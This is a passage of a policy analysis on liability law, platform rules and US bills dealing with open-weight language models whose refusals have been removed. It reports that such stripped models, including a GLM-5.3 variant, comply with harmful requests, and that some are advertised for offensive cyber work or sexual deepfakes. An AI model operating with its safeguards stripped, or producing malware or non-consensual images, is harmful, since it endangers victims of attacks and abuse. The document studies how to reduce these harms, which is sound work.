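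The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software and AI. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market also counts as a manufacturer.

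If a shop buys used drones, removes their altitude limits and resells them, anyone injured because of that change can claim against the shop. The shop isn't liable for defects in parts it didn't change. A substantial modification also restarts the period after which claims expire, normally ten years. A Tesla owner who unlocks their own car doesn't become a manufacturer, because they aren't putting it on the market. The victim of a crash could still sue the owner under ordinary liability law.

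Whether a change is substantial depends on the safety law for that product. For ordinary consumer goods, the original risk assessment must not have foreseen the change, and the change must create a different hazard or increase the risk. For AI models, Hacker and Holweg argue that courts should use the AI Act's definition, so that the same company becomes both provider and manufacturer. That would be simpler, but it would make the choice of test more important, because if courts also adopted the one-third threshold, a company that sold a model with its refusals removed could escape both sets of duties.

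The directive will probably matter more for devices than for language models. It covers death, injury, and damage to consumers' property or data, but not money lost to fraud or the harm done by a fake nude image. Victims of those harms have to rely on national law and usually have to prove fault. The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably includes many of the modified models on Hugging Face.

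Hacker and Holweg propose dividing responsibility between the original developer and the modifier by running the same tests on both versions of the model. If only the modified version produces the harmful output, they would normally hold the modifier alone liable. They suggest a voluntary archive of original models to make the comparison possible.

When someone has removed a model's refusals, this comparison would nearly always clear the developer, because the original model declines the request. Yet the developer put the knowledge into the model and may have known that someone could remove the refusals in minutes. Hacker and Holweg themselves cite a 1995 Ohio judgment that failing to design against foreseeable misuse can be a defect. A court could apply that reasoning to a model whose refusals are very easy to remove. The developer's best defence would be evidence that it tested the model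 without refusals before release and found the remaining risk acceptable.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for devices and software that connect to other devices or networks. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72 hours. The main design duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act excludes cars covered by the EU's vehicle safety rules, so it doesn't apply to Tesla's region lock. It appears to cover most consumer drones.

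Makers have to protect a product's programs, settings and commands against changes that the *user* hasn't authorised. This duty protects owners from strangers and doesn't require makers to stop owners from removing restrictions. For example, it requires a drone maker to prevent an outsider from taking over the aircraft through a shared Wi-Fi password, but not to prevent an owner from deliberately installing altered firmware.

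The reporting duty follows the same principle. A flaw counts as actively exploited only if a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, so the maker needn't report owners who use one to unlock their own drones. But signed firmware and verified start-up make tampering harder for both strangers and owners, so a maker that adopts them to comply with the Act will probably strengthen its restrictions too.

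Someone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others takes on the manufacturer's duties for the changed part, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall security. A shop that sold drones with altered firmware might therefore have to provide security updates for them. The Act also gives owners part of what Humphries wanted for abandoned products. Makers generally have to support a product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time, and must tell buyers at the time of sale when support will end.

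### Hugging Face's policy and its practice

Hugging Face's content policy bans material designed to "disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. A later copy of the policy in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* also requires people who upload a model to take steps beforehand to minimise the risk of it generating child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove content and close accounts, and users can challenge its decisions.

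None of these rules bans removing a model's refusals. The cybersecurity rule depends on what a model is designed for, and a model that answers everything may have no particular purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, made this argument, saying that abliteration "turns a model into an answering machine" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Transformer).

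The argument doesn't help when the uploader advertises the model for attacks. In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a modified version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose name indicated it was for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another abliterated version of GLM-5.3, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other accounts advertised models for offensive security work, and the makers of one claimed to have tested it by producing working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one such model and left others.

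Some of these models may be intended for legitimate work, since companies pay people to attack their systems with permission, which is also called offensive security. But the policy bans content that attempts to generate malicious code, and it makes no exception for authorised testing. If Hugging Face wants to allow models for this work, it should say so in the policy and explain what evidence of a legitimate purpose it accepts.

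Hugging Face acts more decisively against files that harm the people who download them. In May 2026 it disabled a repository that posed as an OpenAI privacy tool and stole data from Windows computers, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). The page showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though its creators had probably inflated the number. Researchers found six similar repositories, including one that posed as an uncensored model. Malicious files like these are easier to judge than abliterated models because the file directly causes the harm.

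Hugging Face has less excuse for its record on sexual images. Its 2023 post *Announcing our new Community Policy* named consent as a core value. Yet OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) reports that seven of nine image-editing tools the research group AI Forensics tested on the site made fake nude images, even though the testers did not try to get past safeguards. Some of the images showed children. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* had earlier found models made specifically to produce pornographic images of named celebrities, which leaves little doubt about how people will use them.

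GitHub, which hosts software projects, has a broader rule on such images. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* bans projects that are designed for, encourage or suggest making them. GitHub also considers how a project is configured and marketed, which makes the rule harder to evade by changing the project's name.

### The response in Congress

On 22 April 2026, researchers from NCITE, a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, showed members of Congress how uncensored models can produce guidance for attacks (Battafarano, *NCITE Leads Congressional Workshop on "Jailbroken" AI Risks*). The House Committee on Homeland Security hosted the closed-door session and said afterwards that extremists were increasingly turning to such models. The bills that followed mostly concern the companies that develop the most powerful systems.

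In June two members of the House published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which they later split into separate bills. The draft included a government report on the security of model weights and open-source software. By September several of the bills had cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached a full House vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Another of the bills, the FRONTIER Act, went to a different committee. It would require developers of the most capable models to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept outside reviews.

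The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded, but the revenue test would probably exclude most free releases anyway, and therefore nearly all modified models.

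The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November, comes closer to addressing the problem. It would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine powerful models before their first release and again after "substantial modifications", according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Each review would take 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. This could work for a company that updates its own model, but it would be very hard to enforce against an outsider who removes the refusals in ten minutes and publishes the result anonymously.

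The same sponsor's China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese-developed open-weight models off government devices. That might protect federal agencies, but it wouldn't stop anyone else from downloading a modified model.

The published accounts of these bills don't mention any duty for hosts to look for or remove modified models. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers and that many have promised to investigate AI companies, but that it is unclear what legislation they will pursue.

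### Whether hosts should remove modified models

The main argument for hosts taking down stripped models is that it makes them less convenient to get. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's restrictions themselves, but that offering a stripped model to everybody is different. Many people who would download a ready-made model won't learn to modify one or search less familiar websites for it.

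Removing restrictions also becomes more valuable as open-weight models improve. A small model that complies with every request but answers badly is much less of a concern. In September, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed.

The main objection to deleting models is that they come back. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* then reported that some of them were on Hugging Face. Even if all 5,000 came from Civitai's deletions, they would be at most about a tenth of the deleted models. Others may have gone elsewhere, so the figure doesn't show how far deletion reduced the total supply. It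 suggests that people don't re-upload everything, and that deletion would work better if hosts shared digital fingerprints of the files they remove. Fingerprints match only exact copies, though, so they would miss a model that had been compressed.

Taking down modified models could also interfere with legitimate work. Security researchers use models without safeguards, and police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks, experts told NPR. NCITE needed such models for its demonstration to Congress. But a competent researcher can remove a model's safeguards as quickly as a criminal can, so losing the ready-made copy is seldom a serious obstacle. Takedowns would do more harm to studies that compare many published models or track how they spread, including much of the research on how common they are.

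A host could avoid most of this loss by restricting access to some models instead of deleting them. It could still remove models that their makers advertise for crime or for sexual images of real people, and ask for proof of identity and purpose before anyone downloads a highly capable model that doesn't refuse requests. Less capable models could stay public. Having users tick a box to accept conditions, as they had to for the remaining GLM-5.3 model, wouldn't be enough, because criminals could do the same.

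To apply this rule, the host would have to test what popular modified models can do, which takes more work than searching their names for words such as "abliterated". But a rule based on names mostly leads uploaders to choose different ones. Hugging Face could begin with the most downloaded models and the few accounts that redistribute the most copies, then publish how many of the removed files reappear.
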